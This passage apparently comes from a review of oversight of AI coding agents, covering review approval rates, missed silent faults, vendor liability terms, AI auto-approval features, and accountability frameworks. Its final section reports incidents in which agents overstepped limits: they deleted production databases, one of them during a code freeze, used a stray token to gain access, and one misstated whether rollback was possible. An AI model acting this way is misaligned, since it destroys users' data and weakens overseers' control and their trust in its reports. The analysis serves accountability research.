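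The agents' changes did not get shorter over the period, which makes it less likely that the work became easier to check. The number of reviews a person had done also predicted approval much better than the date did. If better agents were the whole explanation, the date would probably matter more, because everyone got the new versions at about the same time.

The median time from opening a pull request to its review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues suspect that changes waited longer in a queue while reviewers spent less time reading them, but nobody recorded reading time.

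One explanation for this is habituation, in which a reviewer who has approved many good changes stops looking closely at the next. In the extreme case, called ritual review, the decision to approve no longer depends on the reviewer's understanding of the change. A second explanation is workload, which Yu and colleagues think may contribute. A third is justified trust, meaning that the agents improved or reviewers learned what the agents were good at, so more approvals were the right response.

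Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation because reviewers whose approvals rose more also tended to have a larger fall in comments (a correlation of −0.56). This is weaker evidence than it appears. Reviewers have to explain the changes they request, so they would comment less as they approved more, even if they read every line as carefully as before. Better code would also give them less to object to. The study doesn't measure the quality of the agents' code over time, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't rule out justified trust.

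Some evidence suggests that agents' commits cause fewer problems than people's. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that developers reverted Claude Code's commits 32% less often than people's. It also looked at the last commit to a file before a person fixed a bug there. Claude Code, OpenHands and Aider each made that commit between 0.33 and 0.56 times as often as their share of all commits would predict. But this counts only bugs that people fixed, and agents make many of the repairs to their own code. In contrast, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the odds of a follow-up fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' merges as for people's.

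Neither result would settle whether the reviewers' trust is justified, because that depends on change over time. Researchers could compare the share of each reviewer's early and late approvals that needed a fix afterwards. If that share stayed level while approvals rose, the reviewers had good reason to relax, but if it rose, they were letting more faults through.

Reviewers don't think they are careless with agents' code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, most of whom reported trusting AI-authored pull requests less at first than people's, but doing much the same range of checks. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. These findings suggest that not everybody approves agents' work without reading it. However, the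 survey records what people believe about their own checking, which they turn out to judge poorly.

### What people miss when they oversee an agent

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained a fault that made the automated checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent fault, which passed the checks but broke a requirement in the task description. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

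They fixed the silent fault in 28 of 71 tasks. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Few had been idle, as the researchers found when they traced each attempt:

| How far participants got with the silent fault | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Started the task | 71 |
| Checked something beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 40 |
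| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognized the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

In two more tasks, participants fixed the fault by other routes. The most common failure was checking something that wasn't relevant to the fault. In one task, the agent's code added up a member's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, since the total should be zero. In five tasks, participants produced evidence of the fault but misread it.

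Beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with agents made no difference. People spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they fixed the fault, 10.8 minutes on average compared with 5.8. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants their results, and the success rate then rose from 28% to 51%. Participants chose better checks but did not check more often, and their confidence hardly changed.

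The results also hint that caution fades quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. The pattern resembles habituation within a single afternoon, and relaxing was a mistake here because the later task still contained a fault.

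The participants directed an agent on small exercises with planted faults, and some said the low stakes gave them little reason to try harder. None of them reviewed code written by a person, so the experiment can't show that agents' faults are harder to spot than people's. It most closely matches the situation where the developer who started the agent is the only one to check its work. There, the developer's confidence in a change seems to be almost no evidence that the change is correct.

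### Which faults get through

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest count of problems in agents' code. The study analysed 302,579 commits, from 6,299 GitHub projects, that each carried a visible sign of one of five AI coding tools. It checked the files before and after each commit using static analysis, which looks for suspicious patterns in code without running it. It counted a problem as introduced by the commit if the problem appeared only afterwards and on a line the commit had changed.

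| Type of problem | Number | Share | Typical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells (code that works but is hard to maintain) | 432,748 | 89.3% | Catching every error and ignoring it |
| Correctness | 28,931 | 6.0% | Using a variable that nobody defined |
| Security | 22,687 | 4.7% | Building a file path from unchecked input |

About 9% of the AI commits introduced at least one problem, from 7.5% for Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini. The correctness problems came from 1,650 commits, roughly one in 180, so a few commits contained very many of them. AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added. They added more correctness problems than they removed, and about one and a half times as many security problems as they removed.

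Some of these were real failures that people later had to repair. In librealsense, Intel's software for depth cameras, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant that it never defined. A maintainer fixed it three weeks later. Devin made a similar mistake in Firecrawl, a tool for collecting web pages, and it took 42 days to fix. Of the problems that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project.

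Liu and colleagues' results are more informative about the problems agents leave behind than about what reviewers miss. They have no figures for people's commits because they did not trust any method of identifying commits made without AI. They searched every branch, so some of the commits may never have reached a reviewer or the main version. Reviewers may also have seen some of the surviving problems and thought them harmless. When Liu and colleagues checked a sample by hand, about 86% of the reported problems were real.

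A program found all of these problems, and a team could run it before every merge, so human reviewers matter least for these faults. The program wouldn't flag the shop's price change, because storing prices in cents is good code. Liu and colleagues say that their tools don't cover faults in a system's architecture.

### What AI reviewers catch

AI tools already do much of the reviewing. Duma and colleagues found that 58.8% of reviewed agent-authored pull requests had reviews only from AI tools, which also wrote 71.6% of all the comments. In projects with both agent-authored and human-authored pull requests, AI tools were also the only reviewers for 52.9% of the reviewed human-authored ones.

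There is less evidence on what reviewers find. Kamalı and colleagues cite a study in which reviewers with AI help reported more minor problems but no more serious ones, and they suggest that the tools draw attention to whatever is easy to spot. Practitioners disagree about how well the tools work. In the documents that Agarwal and colleagues collected, one writer says a review tool caught 82% of planted bugs with a 15% false positive rate, while another complains that such tools flag style and miss faults that appear only under heavy load. Agarwal and colleagues therefore treat the effect of full automation on code quality as contested. Models have improved quickly, so older results probably understate what current ones find.

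Qodo's *Already Fixed Too Late* (2026) reports on bugs that developers fixed after the pull requests that introduced them had been reviewed by both people and automated tools. Qodo blames reviewing a change without the rest of the code. Qodo sells an AI reviewer and used it for the analysis, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Because the study covers only bugs that got through, it also can't show how many the same reviewers caught. The explanation is still plausible, because a fault in how two files work together may not be visible in the changed lines.

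If missing context is the main weakness, AI reviewers should eventually catch this kind of fault better than people do. Ben has time to read the changed lines and perhaps the file around them, while an AI reviewer can search the whole repository for everything that reads the price. In the invoice experiment, where eight agents disagreed about rounding, a reviewer with the complete specification would have had a good chance of noticing the conflict.

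A developer in Dorner and colleagues' survey raised a different worry, that when AI both writes and reviews code, "the AI doesn't catch the mistake because it generated it". A new session has no memory of writing the code and can have quite different instructions, so it may well find the first session's careless errors. It is less likely to find an error that comes from a wrong assumption if it would make the same assumption from the same files. A team could use another company's model as the reviewer, but this would not help when the code depends on a fact that isn't in the files.

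### Errors that need another team's knowledge

The central question is whether errors that take another team's knowledge to catch escape more often when agents replace work that teams used to do together. Sorting errors by where someone would have to look to notice them helps answer it.

| Where the missing fact is | Example in the shop | Who could notice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the changed lines | The new code uses a variable that nobody defined | An automated check or any careful reviewer | Counts by Liu and colleagues, without a human comparison |
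| Elsewhere in the repository | The report file reads the prices that the order file stores | Chen, or an AI reviewer that reads all the code | Cases from Qodo, which has a commercial interest |
| Outside the repository | The finance department copies the monthly total by hand | Chen | No counts |

More errors may now escape review. A second person takes part in agents' merges about half as often as in people's, so someone like Chen is less likely to see a change. The studies of Qt, VTK and ITK suggest that participation in review matters for quality. The people who do take part in agents' merges are mostly those who started the agents, and in the experiment such people missed most silent faults even though the task description contained everything they needed. Violations of a requirement that nobody has written down must be even harder to catch.

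Human review was not very good at catching errors before coding agents either. Reviewers at Microsoft seldom commented on defects, and in the average project about half of the changes people write themselves never reach a second person. Researchers who tested whether coordination prevents failures found small effects or none. An agent that reads the whole repository should also make fewer mistakes about how files fit together, which may have been the most common kind of cross-team error. If so, cross-team errors could become rarer overall, while the few that depend on unwritten facts become more common.

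Dautovi and Wu (2026), in *VeeReview*, come closest to a direct comparison. They matched 1,454 agent-written pull requests with human-written ones from the same projects, and used a program that includes a language model to judge whether each change came with suitable evidence of testing. One category covered changes to an interface between parts of a system, which call for testing the parts together and are where another team's assumptions are most likely to matter. Agents and people did not differ significantly in that category, and agents did slightly better in the other three. But the program's verdicts matched human ones in only 4% to 60% of cases, depending on the category, below the 80% minimum the researchers had set. The two human raters also agreed only weakly with each other, so Dautovi and Wu do not treat the differences as confirmed.

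The studies of follow-up fixes don't show whether agents make more cross-team errors than people do, because they don't record what kind of knowledge each fix required. Suppose that 1,000 changes by people lead to 25 faults and 1,000 changes by agents lead to 40. If 10 of the faults in each group needed another team's knowledge, agents would be no worse at cross-team errors. With the same totals, if the numbers were instead 5 for people and 20 for agents, cross-team errors would account for the whole difference.

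Researchers would therefore have to read the fixes and decide, for each fault, where the missing fact was. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026) offers one way to find such fixes, by searching for commit messages such as "fixed bug introduced by Copilot". This search finds only cases in which a developer noticed the fault, blamed the tool and wrote it down, so it could show what cross-team errors look like but not how often they happen. A company has better evidence, because it can trace an incident to a change and ask the people involved who knew what.

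Code-owner rules allow another test. When a project starts requiring approval from a file's owners, some changes begin to reach people from other teams and others do not. Researchers could compare cross-team faults before and after the rule, separately for changes by agents and by people. If the owners' reviews prevent such faults, the number should drop, especially for agents, whose changes otherwise reach fewer people. A drop would be hard to see for faults like the one in Chen's report, because nobody would have changed his file.

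A planted-fault experiment could test that case. A company could take real changes, add a fault to each that only one other team would recognize, and send them to reviewers from that team, reviewers from elsewhere, or an AI reviewer with access to the whole repository. Nobody appears to have done this. Until somebody does, Ana cannot tell whether Chen's absence from the review let a fault through, and she may first learn of one from a wrong total in the accounts.

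## How contracts, platforms and records assign responsibility

If the wrong total in Chen's report reaches the accounts, two sets of rules affect who has to answer for it. When the shop signed up for a coding agent, it accepted terms of service that assign responsibility for the code the agent produces. The shop's GitHub settings determined who could approve and merge the change, and GitHub recorded those actions. The settings are independent of the terms of service, which don't mention them.

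### What providers leave to their users

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares 14 policy documents from the providers of nine AI coding tools, including ChatGPT, Copilot, Claude and Cursor. Two researchers read each document for its terms on ownership, responsibility, data and delegated use. The providers generally give users the rights to the generated code and make them responsible for whether it is correct and legal.

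AI companies' terms divide responsibility with users in different ways. Under OpenAI's terms, users own the output and must evaluate its accuracy, "using human review as appropriate". Anthropic's consumer terms limit its total liability to the amount the user paid or $100, whichever is greater. Replit and Cursor require users to cover the companies' losses from certain claims, such as those arising from unauthorized use of Cursor. OpenAI offers enterprise customers some protection against claims about its output, but not if they disabled or ignored the relevant safety features.

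*Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) found the same pattern in generative AI services more broadly. Every service it examined made users solely responsible for the output, and none explained how users could control what the model did with their input.

Software companies used similar disclaimers long before AI, but at that time the customer's own developers wrote the code. Treude thinks the arrangement made sense when AI tools were sophisticated autocomplete. But the terms treat handing a whole task to an agent as just another way of using a tool.

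The contracts divide responsibility between the provider and the customer, which here is the shop. They also leave open whether Ana, who started the agent, Ben, who approved the change, or the manager who chose the settings should answer for the result within the shop. Treude suggests separating responsibility for starting an agent, approving its plan, carrying out the change and merging it, so that people know who has each duty before anything fails.

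### Nine events and five questions

Farrag and Saber took up this suggestion for four agents: GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. The September 2026 version of their study covers 121 documents, or 107 without duplicates. These include the four products' documentation, GitHub's descriptions of its own controls, and 18 policy documents from seven providers. The researchers picked the first 71 by judgement, then added the other 50 by applying one search rule to all four products, because they had originally searched some vendors' pages much more thoroughly than others.

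They divided the work into nine events: assigning the task, approving a plan, writing the change, opening the pull request, running the checks, reviewing, approving, merging and deploying. For each event, they looked for answers to up to five questions, which they call dimensions of accountability.

| Dimension | Question | Example from Copilot's cloud agent |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Who may do this? | Only people with permission to change the repository can assign the agent a task |
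| Execution | Who did it, and under whose name? | Commits name Copilot as author and the person who started the task as co-author |
| Verification | Who has to check, and does anything enforce it? | By default, GitHub's automated workflows don't run on the agent's pull request until a person approves them |
| Consequence | Whom do the terms make responsible? | The user |
| Record | What trace remains? | A signed commit with a link to the agent's session log |

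The terms barely cover these events. Farrag and Saber searched all 18 policy documents for words that name them and found none for five of the events, including merging and opening a pull request. Words for the other four appeared 70 times, but always with another meaning, such as assigning a contract to another company or approving a legal settlement. The terms make the user responsible for "output" in general, so they don't establish whether the duty to check falls at the review, the approval or the merge.

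On verification, Farrag and Saber ask whether work can continue without the check, and whether a person performs it:

| | A person checks | Software checks |
|---|---|---|
| Work can't continue without the check | Required approval by a colleague | Required automated tests; Cursor's agent approving low-risk changes |
| Work can continue | Advice to review changes before merging | AI reviewers that comment on every pull request |

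The researchers list 18 mechanisms, 15 of which pause the work until someone or something has checked it. Thirteen of those 15 are opt-in, or customers can switch them off or bypass them. For nine, the vendor doesn't clearly state whether the mechanism is on by default, so the researchers had to infer it.

An independent coder classified 13 of the mechanisms again without seeing the original labels. The coders agreed on 12 of 13 decisions about whether the mechanism stops the work and on 11 of 12 about who performs the check. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when coders agree on everything, was 0.81 for the first question and 0.75 for the second. With so few cases, these values are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the second runs from 0.28 to 1. Both disagreements concerned the rule that stops Copilot from approving its own pull requests. The second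 coder couldn't find the rule in the archive because the web address had returned an error page, so the researchers corrected the archive.

The classification is therefore reasonably reproducible, but one person coded most of the rest. Later readers also refuted five of the study's eight claims that the documentation omitted something, so the study is more reliable on what the vendors wrote than on what they left out.

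### A product that does the user's checking

Cursor provides the study's clearest conflict. The product was renamed Grok Build on 30 November 2026 (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026), but the documents in the study use the old name. The *Terms of Service* of Anysphere, which makes Cursor, make users "responsible for evaluating, and bearing all risks associated with" any code Cursor suggests. The company had warned users that they bore these risks since June 2025 (Schneider, *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*, 2025).

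Cursor's documentation also describes a feature that evaluates pull requests and can approve them for the user. A customer writes the criteria for approval and sets the highest level of risk that the feature may approve. The feature then estimates the risk of each pull request, using the customer's policy files and the findings of AI reviewers. It can approve a pull request within the limit, but it withholds approval if the risk is above the limit or if an AI reviewer has found something that a person needs to look at.

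Suppose the shop's manager set this limit in March. In June, Ana's agent edits the order file to store prices in cents. The edit is short, the tests pass and the AI reviewer finds no problems, so the feature could well rate the risk as low and approve the change. If the shop's GitHub settings require one approval, the change can now go in without anyone reading it. The terms still made the shop responsible for evaluating the change, but the closest anyone there came to doing so was when the manager set the limit in March.

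Farrag and Saber don't regard this as a contradiction in the contract. On an ordinary reading, a customer who delegates a duty still has it, even if the delegate is the provider's own product. They object that the approval looks the same whether a person or the product judged the change, so it doesn't show whether the customer did what the contract requires.

The case rests largely on one page of documentation, and the researchers did not observe how customers use the feature, which seems to be off by default. Larger customers may have a separate agreement with Anysphere that replaces the standard terms. For everyone else, the standard terms limit Anysphere's liability to six months of payments or $100, whichever is greater, so the shop could recover little of the cost of incorrect accounts.

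Cursor is no longer the only company to offer this. GitHub announced on 1 September that administrators can let Copilot give approvals that count towards a project's required number (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The option is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files, so the shop could allow it for help pages but not for payments. GitHub cancels Copilot's approval if somebody adds commits afterwards, as it does with a person's approval.

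GitHub separates some of these roles. Ana can't approve a pull request that she asked Copilot's agent to create, and the agent can't approve its own. But a few days before its September announcement that Copilot can approve pull requests, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's automatic reviews to those written by bots, including that agent. The September announcement doesn't exclude bot-written pull requests, so Copilot might write a change in one session and approve it in another.

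### What an approval leaves out

GitHub would record the same approval whether Ben studied Ana's change for an hour or approved it without opening it. If the shop doesn't require approvals, he could also read every line and merge the change without submitting a review, leaving no sign that he had checked anything. The rule that holds back workflows on Copilot's pull requests requires only that somebody click a button.

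Agents make it less clear who approved a change. GitHub's audit log, which lists actions in an organization's account, has a field for whether an AI agent performed the action. But a Cursor automation uses its creator's account until the team takes it over, and then uses a shared account. Farrag and Saber found nothing in the documentation to confirm that GitHub would mark approvals from the shared account as an agent's.

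They also argue that after seven months nobody could tell from the published record who had endorsed a change, because the audit log keeps reviews for only 180 days and doesn't distinguish approvals from comments. This is an overstatement, because GitHub also shows approvals on the pull request page, separately from comments, which is why Yu and colleagues could count them. An investigator could probably find out that Ben approved the change, but not what he understood when he approved it.

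Farrag and Saber found no document, from GitHub or the four vendors, that describes a record of whether a reviewer read the code. Many of their other claims of absence proved wrong, but later readings of the same pages confirmed this one. They take seriously the objection that such a record would be useless, because reading leaves no natural trace and a company that forced reviewers to produce one would learn only that they had complied. The study contains no dispute or incident in which the missing record mattered. The researchers predict that people will be least involved at the events that the terms do not address and for which no record shows a check. Others could test this with project histories.

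### When changes arrive faster than anyone can understand them

The missing record would matter little if reviewers understood what they approved. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, argue that past a certain volume they can't. They define a responsibility vacuum as a situation in which a decision was made but nobody had both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it. In symbols, for a decision D and any entity E:

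Vacuum(D) ⇔ Occurred(D) ∧ ∀E: ¬(Authority(E, D) ∧ Capacity(E, D))

A vacuum exists when a decision is made and no one has both authority and capacity. Authority is the formal right to make the decision, whether or not the person understands it. Capacity is the ability to work out, in the time available, what the change does, why, and how it might fail. A vacuum can exist even if somebody understood the change. For example, there would be one if Ben had the right to approve the new price format but no time to study it, Chen knew exactly what it would break but had no say, and no one else had both authority and capacity.

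Romanchuk and Bondar compare G, the rate at which changes need approval, with H, the rate at which a reviewer can understand them. Suppose Ben has three hours a week for reviews, about the median in the survey by Dorner and colleagues, and normally needs half an hour to understand a change, so H is six changes a week. If pressed, he can understand a change in as little as 15 minutes.

| Changes per week (G) | G ÷ H | Time for each | Result |
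|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 36 minutes | Ben understands every change |
| 12 | 2 | 15 minutes | He only just keeps up |
| 30 | 5 | 6 minutes | He can't understand them all |

The turning point, written τ (tau) in the paper, is 2 for Ben. With 30 changes a week, he could insist on half an hour for each, but the queue would then grow by 24 a week. If the shop doesn't tolerate the queue, he will probably approve whatever passes the tests. Romanchuk and Bondar call this ritual review.

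They expect extra automated checks to make this worse. A passing check takes a second to read, while the code takes many minutes, so a busy reviewer who sees more passing checks will read less code. After a failure, the explanation is circular. The manager asks Ben, who relied on the tests, which covered only what somebody had thought to test. The harness had marked the task complete because the agent reported that it was.

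The paper offers no data and states that its argument needs none, since for any fixed H there is some G that exceeds it. This is true, but it doesn't tell a company whether its own G already exceeds its H. A rise in the rate at which reviewers approve agents' changes would fit the argument, but it would also fit agents getting better. An agent that explains a change well might raise H, and a good test can spare Ben from looking for the faults it covers. It would take data to find out whether he spends the time he saves on reading other code.

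The claim that review stops working beyond τ is also too strong. Instead of spending six minutes on each of the 30 changes, Ben could spend 15 minutes on each of the 12 that look most dangerous and approve the other 18 unread. The vacuum would then cover only those 18, and if he chose well, they might all be trivial. But he would still have to recognize a dangerous change from its summary, and the price change looked harmless.

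### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

Philosophers and social scientists described related problems before coding agents existed. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that the maker or operator of a learning machine can't, in principle, predict its behaviour, and so can't be held morally responsible or liable for it. Society would have to either stop using such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept this gap in responsibility.

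This applies to coding agents only in part. Nobody can predict exactly what Ana's agent will write, but once it has written a change, the code stays the same and a person can read it before it runs. If somebody understands the code, nobody needs to predict the agent. The unpredictability matters more if Ana lets the agent run commands without asking her, because then there may be nothing to read until the harm is done. When the agent runs this way, Anysphere's terms make the user solely responsible for the results and for having safeguards in place.

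Romanchuk and Bondar's vacuum can therefore arise without Matthias's gap. The new price format might be perfectly predictable to anyone who studied it for an hour, but nobody with the authority to approve it had that much time.

Elish (2019) drew on high-profile accidents involving complex automated systems to describe "moral crumple zones", in which the nearest human operator absorbs the responsibility for a failure she had only limited control over. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. Elish is concerned that someone will be blamed unfairly, whereas Matthias worried that there would be nobody it was fair to blame.

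Ben could end up in this position. His name is on the approval, the contract requires the shop to evaluate the code, and a manager looking for the person who let the fault through will find him first. The manager may never ask why he had six minutes. A company may therefore never notice a responsibility vacuum, because there is always a name in its records.

Farrag and Saber add that such a person's control often depends on settings rather than on how careful she is. For example, a pull request set to merge automatically can do so long after the person who approved it has moved on. Under some settings, an agent with write access can add commits after the approval without stopping the merge. GitHub has optional controls that prevent this, but the researchers infer that these are off by default.

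### Can a manager accept the risk for everyone?

A company could try to fill the vacuum by making one manager answer for everything its agents merge. Romanchuk and Bondar list three options, which are to produce fewer changes, to make somebody responsible for batches of changes or a whole system, or to let automated systems decide and treat the results as the organization's liability. They don't think the last option fills the vacuum, because nobody would be responsible for any individual decision. Their formula doesn't settle whether it does, because it doesn't specify whether an AI reviewer could count as E. But even an AI reviewer that understands a change perfectly can't face consequences, which accountability in Bovens's sense requires.

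Suppose the shop's manager signs a monthly statement accepting the risk of all the agents' changes. At 30 changes a week, that covers about 120 in four weeks. If they needed repairs as often as the merged agent changes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied (3.68% within 30 days), she should expect four or five fixes. She can understand this figure, compare it with the time the agents save, and decide which parts of the system the agents may change. If the owner later asks why she allowed unread changes to the order file, she can give reasons, and the owner can judge them and impose consequences.

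She can't explain why the report was wrong by a factor of a hundred, or what else the change might have affected. Because she signed, somebody will face the consequences and the policy has a justification, but her signature doesn't mean that anyone understands the individual change. By the formula, the decision to merge that change still falls into a vacuum, but her decision to run the shop this way doesn't.

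How much this matters depends on who is asking. An insurer might be satisfied with the policy and the fault rate. The finance department wants to know which other figures are wrong, so somebody has to study the change. The arrangement also works only if the manager can see the fault figures and stop the agents. Otherwise, she has taken Ben's place in the crumple zone.

In Wang and Liu's framework, a change becomes eligible for acceptance only after it passes the engineering checks, including having enough evidence that it works. Acceptance is a separate decision, and a manager's willingness to take the risk can't make up for missing evidence. Only people and formal institutions can make that decision. An agent can carry out work and produce evidence, but it can't accept the risk that remains. Under this framework, Copilot's approval could support a person's or institution's decision to accept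 a change, but couldn't substitute for it.

### One final authority or several

Wang and Liu call the distribution of this authority the responsibility topology, and they distinguish two forms. An organization has a single-center topology if one person or role can finally accept or reject the risk and can overrule everybody else without changing the rules. It has a multi-anchor topology if at least two people or roles each have a right of acceptance that the others can't normally override. For a change x that affects the areas of several such authorities, all of them must agree:

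Accept(x) = Accept₁(x) ∧ Accept₂(x) ∧ …

A company's form depends on who can overrule whom, not on how many people or agents it has. A founder who goes from one agent to twenty still has a single-center company. Two engineers have a multi-anchor company if each can make decisions about her own part of the system that the other can't overrule. A company that requires several approvals on GitHub isn't multi-anchor if one manager can override them all.

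Wang and Liu's worked example needs the agreement of one authority for orders and another for payments. Suppose the change has passed every other check:

| Order authority | Payment authority | Status of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Accepts | Accepted |
| Accepts | Hasn't accepted yet | Eligible, waiting |
| Accepts | Nobody holds the role | Not eligible |

The last two rows look the same on a pull request page because both lack an approval. But in one case somebody only has to decide, while in the other the company has to appoint somebody first. If the person responsible for payments left last month, a company that can distinguish the two cases will discover the vacancy before the merge rather than after a failure.

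Job titles alone aren't enough to establish who has this authority, so Wang and Liu would compare the formal rules, the technical permissions and what people do in practice. At the shop, the rules might give Ben the final decision on payments while the settings let Ana merge without him, and everybody might be used to her doing so. Wang and Liu hold that there is no valid way to accept the change as long as rules, permissions and practice conflict.

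A multi-anchor rule would give Chen a say if he were the authority for reports and somebody realized that the price change affected them. The formula covers only the authorities whose areas a change is known to affect, so, like a code-owner file, it can miss people affected in ways nobody has noticed. It also doesn't measure understanding. Three authorities with six minutes each could all approve a change they don't understand, and three approvals look more reassuring than one. Adding authorities slows down every change that needs them all, and there is no evidence yet on whether this catches enough faults to justify the delay, since Wang and Liu offer a theory but don't test it.

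### Recording where code came from

Another approach is to keep a record of how the change was produced. Treude recommends tools that save the prompts, the agent's actions and the model's version, and link them to the resulting code. Copilot's commit messages already link to the session log, and Cursor signs its cloud agents' commits so that GitHub can confirm that they came from Cursor. The vendors do this in different ways, and Farrag and Saber found no definition of how to label an agent's work in the standards they collected.

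Kainan and Hershman describe a fuller scheme. Software attached to the harness logs each session's prompts, tool calls and replies. When somebody commits the code, the software creates a signed statement that names the commit and lists the sessions that contributed to it. The statement includes a digest of each log, a short code calculated from its contents, so that any later change can be detected. It also lists the harness, the model, and the tools and guidelines the agents used. Before deployment, another program checks the statement against the company's rules and can refuse a change that has no statement.

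This would help the shop after the failure, because the log keeps part of the explanation that is otherwise lost when a session ends. Chen could go from the faulty commit to the session and see whether Ana's agent had opened the report file, and whether she had told it how finance uses the total. If the agent never opened the file, the shop would know to change the agent's instructions. An investigator could also look for other commits made with the same model or the same outdated guideline.

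The scheme is less useful for showing that a person checked the change. Every statement must name an owner, but naming a reviewer is optional. In Kainan and Hershman's illustration, the owner and the reviewer have the same email address, so a record can be complete and valid even if no second person saw the change. They acknowledge that a signature proves who produced the statement and that nobody has edited it since, but does not prove that its contents are true or complete. Somebody could also delete the statement, although the check before deployment would then treat it as missing. Kainan and Hershman describe the components but do not report on them in use.

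Some records would show more of the reviewer's judgement. GitHub now lets people give a reason when they dismiss one of Copilot's review comments. The shop could ask Ben to note which inputs he tried and which files he didn't open. He could have an agent write the note, so the manager would need to verify a few. She could also pick ten approved changes every month and ask whoever approved them to explain what each does and what it might break. If Ben can explain eight out of ten, his approvals are decent evidence that somebody understood the code. If he can explain only two, his reviews are mostly a formality, and the shop should let fewer changes through or give him more time.

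## Who answers when an agent's change fails

Ben can take his time explaining last month's changes to his manager. But after a real failure, customers may have lost data, and everyone involved has a reason to prefer one explanation over another. In several of the best-documented failures so far, an agent deleted something. Deletions are easier to notice than the wrong total in Chen's report, and easier to trace to the tool.

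### Agents with access to live systems

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was trying out Replit, a platform on which people build software by describing it to an agent, in a 12-day experiment. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change, but the agent deleted data from his live production database. It then told him that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin recovered the data by hand.

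Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted the blame. In a post that NDTV reproduced, he called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised a refund and an investigation. The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved its rollback system, and worked on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. The separation matters most, because it works even if the agent ignores an instruction and the user isn't watching.

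Amazon disputed who was at fault for an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud computing business. In December 2025, part of AWS stopped working after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. According to The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the outage lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let an agent resolve an issue without intervening, and that such outages were "entirely foreseeable".

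Amazon called the cause user error. It said that somebody had misconfigured a role (a set of permissions), and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It also said that the interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their AWS costs, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had inquired about it. It denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS. Amazon added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production.

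The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. The permissions allowed Kiro to delete the environment, and Kiro chose to do so. Gizmodo grants that a person could have made the same mistake but notes that here an agent made it. Neither side offers evidence on whether agents make this mistake more often than engineers with the same permissions.

An agent can also find permissions that nobody meant to give it. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. A Cursor agent working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, ran into a credential problem. In an unrelated file it found a token, a kind of password for programs, that gave access to the company's cloud provider. It used the token to delete a storage volume that held the production database.

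Better models have not ended such accidents. Antipov (2026) reports in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one and destroyed its database. Backups restored only part of the data. The headline comes from the model's own message, but Antipov presents the case as a lesson for the developer about the consequences of unlimited permissions.

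All four agents had or could find the means to cause the damage, and a person had made that possible. None of the deletions had to go through a pull request, so a careful reviewer like Ben would have had nothing to review. These cases are therefore good evidence for limiting agents' access, but they are little evidence about whether errors escape because teams no longer talk to each other.

### The sign-off rule that Amazon denies

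In March 2026, four serious incidents hit Amazon's retail website in one week, and one kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document about the incidents. The earlier version named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and somebody removed the reference before the meeting to discuss it.

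Fortune (2026) relayed a report that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president at Amazon, would require senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. People often cite this rule as an example of how companies are responding to agents. But Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools, and says the Financial Times corrected some of its original claims. Fortune also cites internal documents, obtained by CNBC, in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop, which may or may not have meant extra approvals. The sign-off rule is therefore best treated as a proposal that the company disputes.

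By Amazon's account, only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved code written by AI. In that one incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon describes the cause as "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with its own description. The wiki was out of date, the tool presented its contents as current, the engineer trusted the tool, and Amazon's systems let one mistake spread too far. A company that wants to prevent the next incident has to work on several of these problems, and it doesn't need to decide which was the real cause.

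### How many failures involve agents

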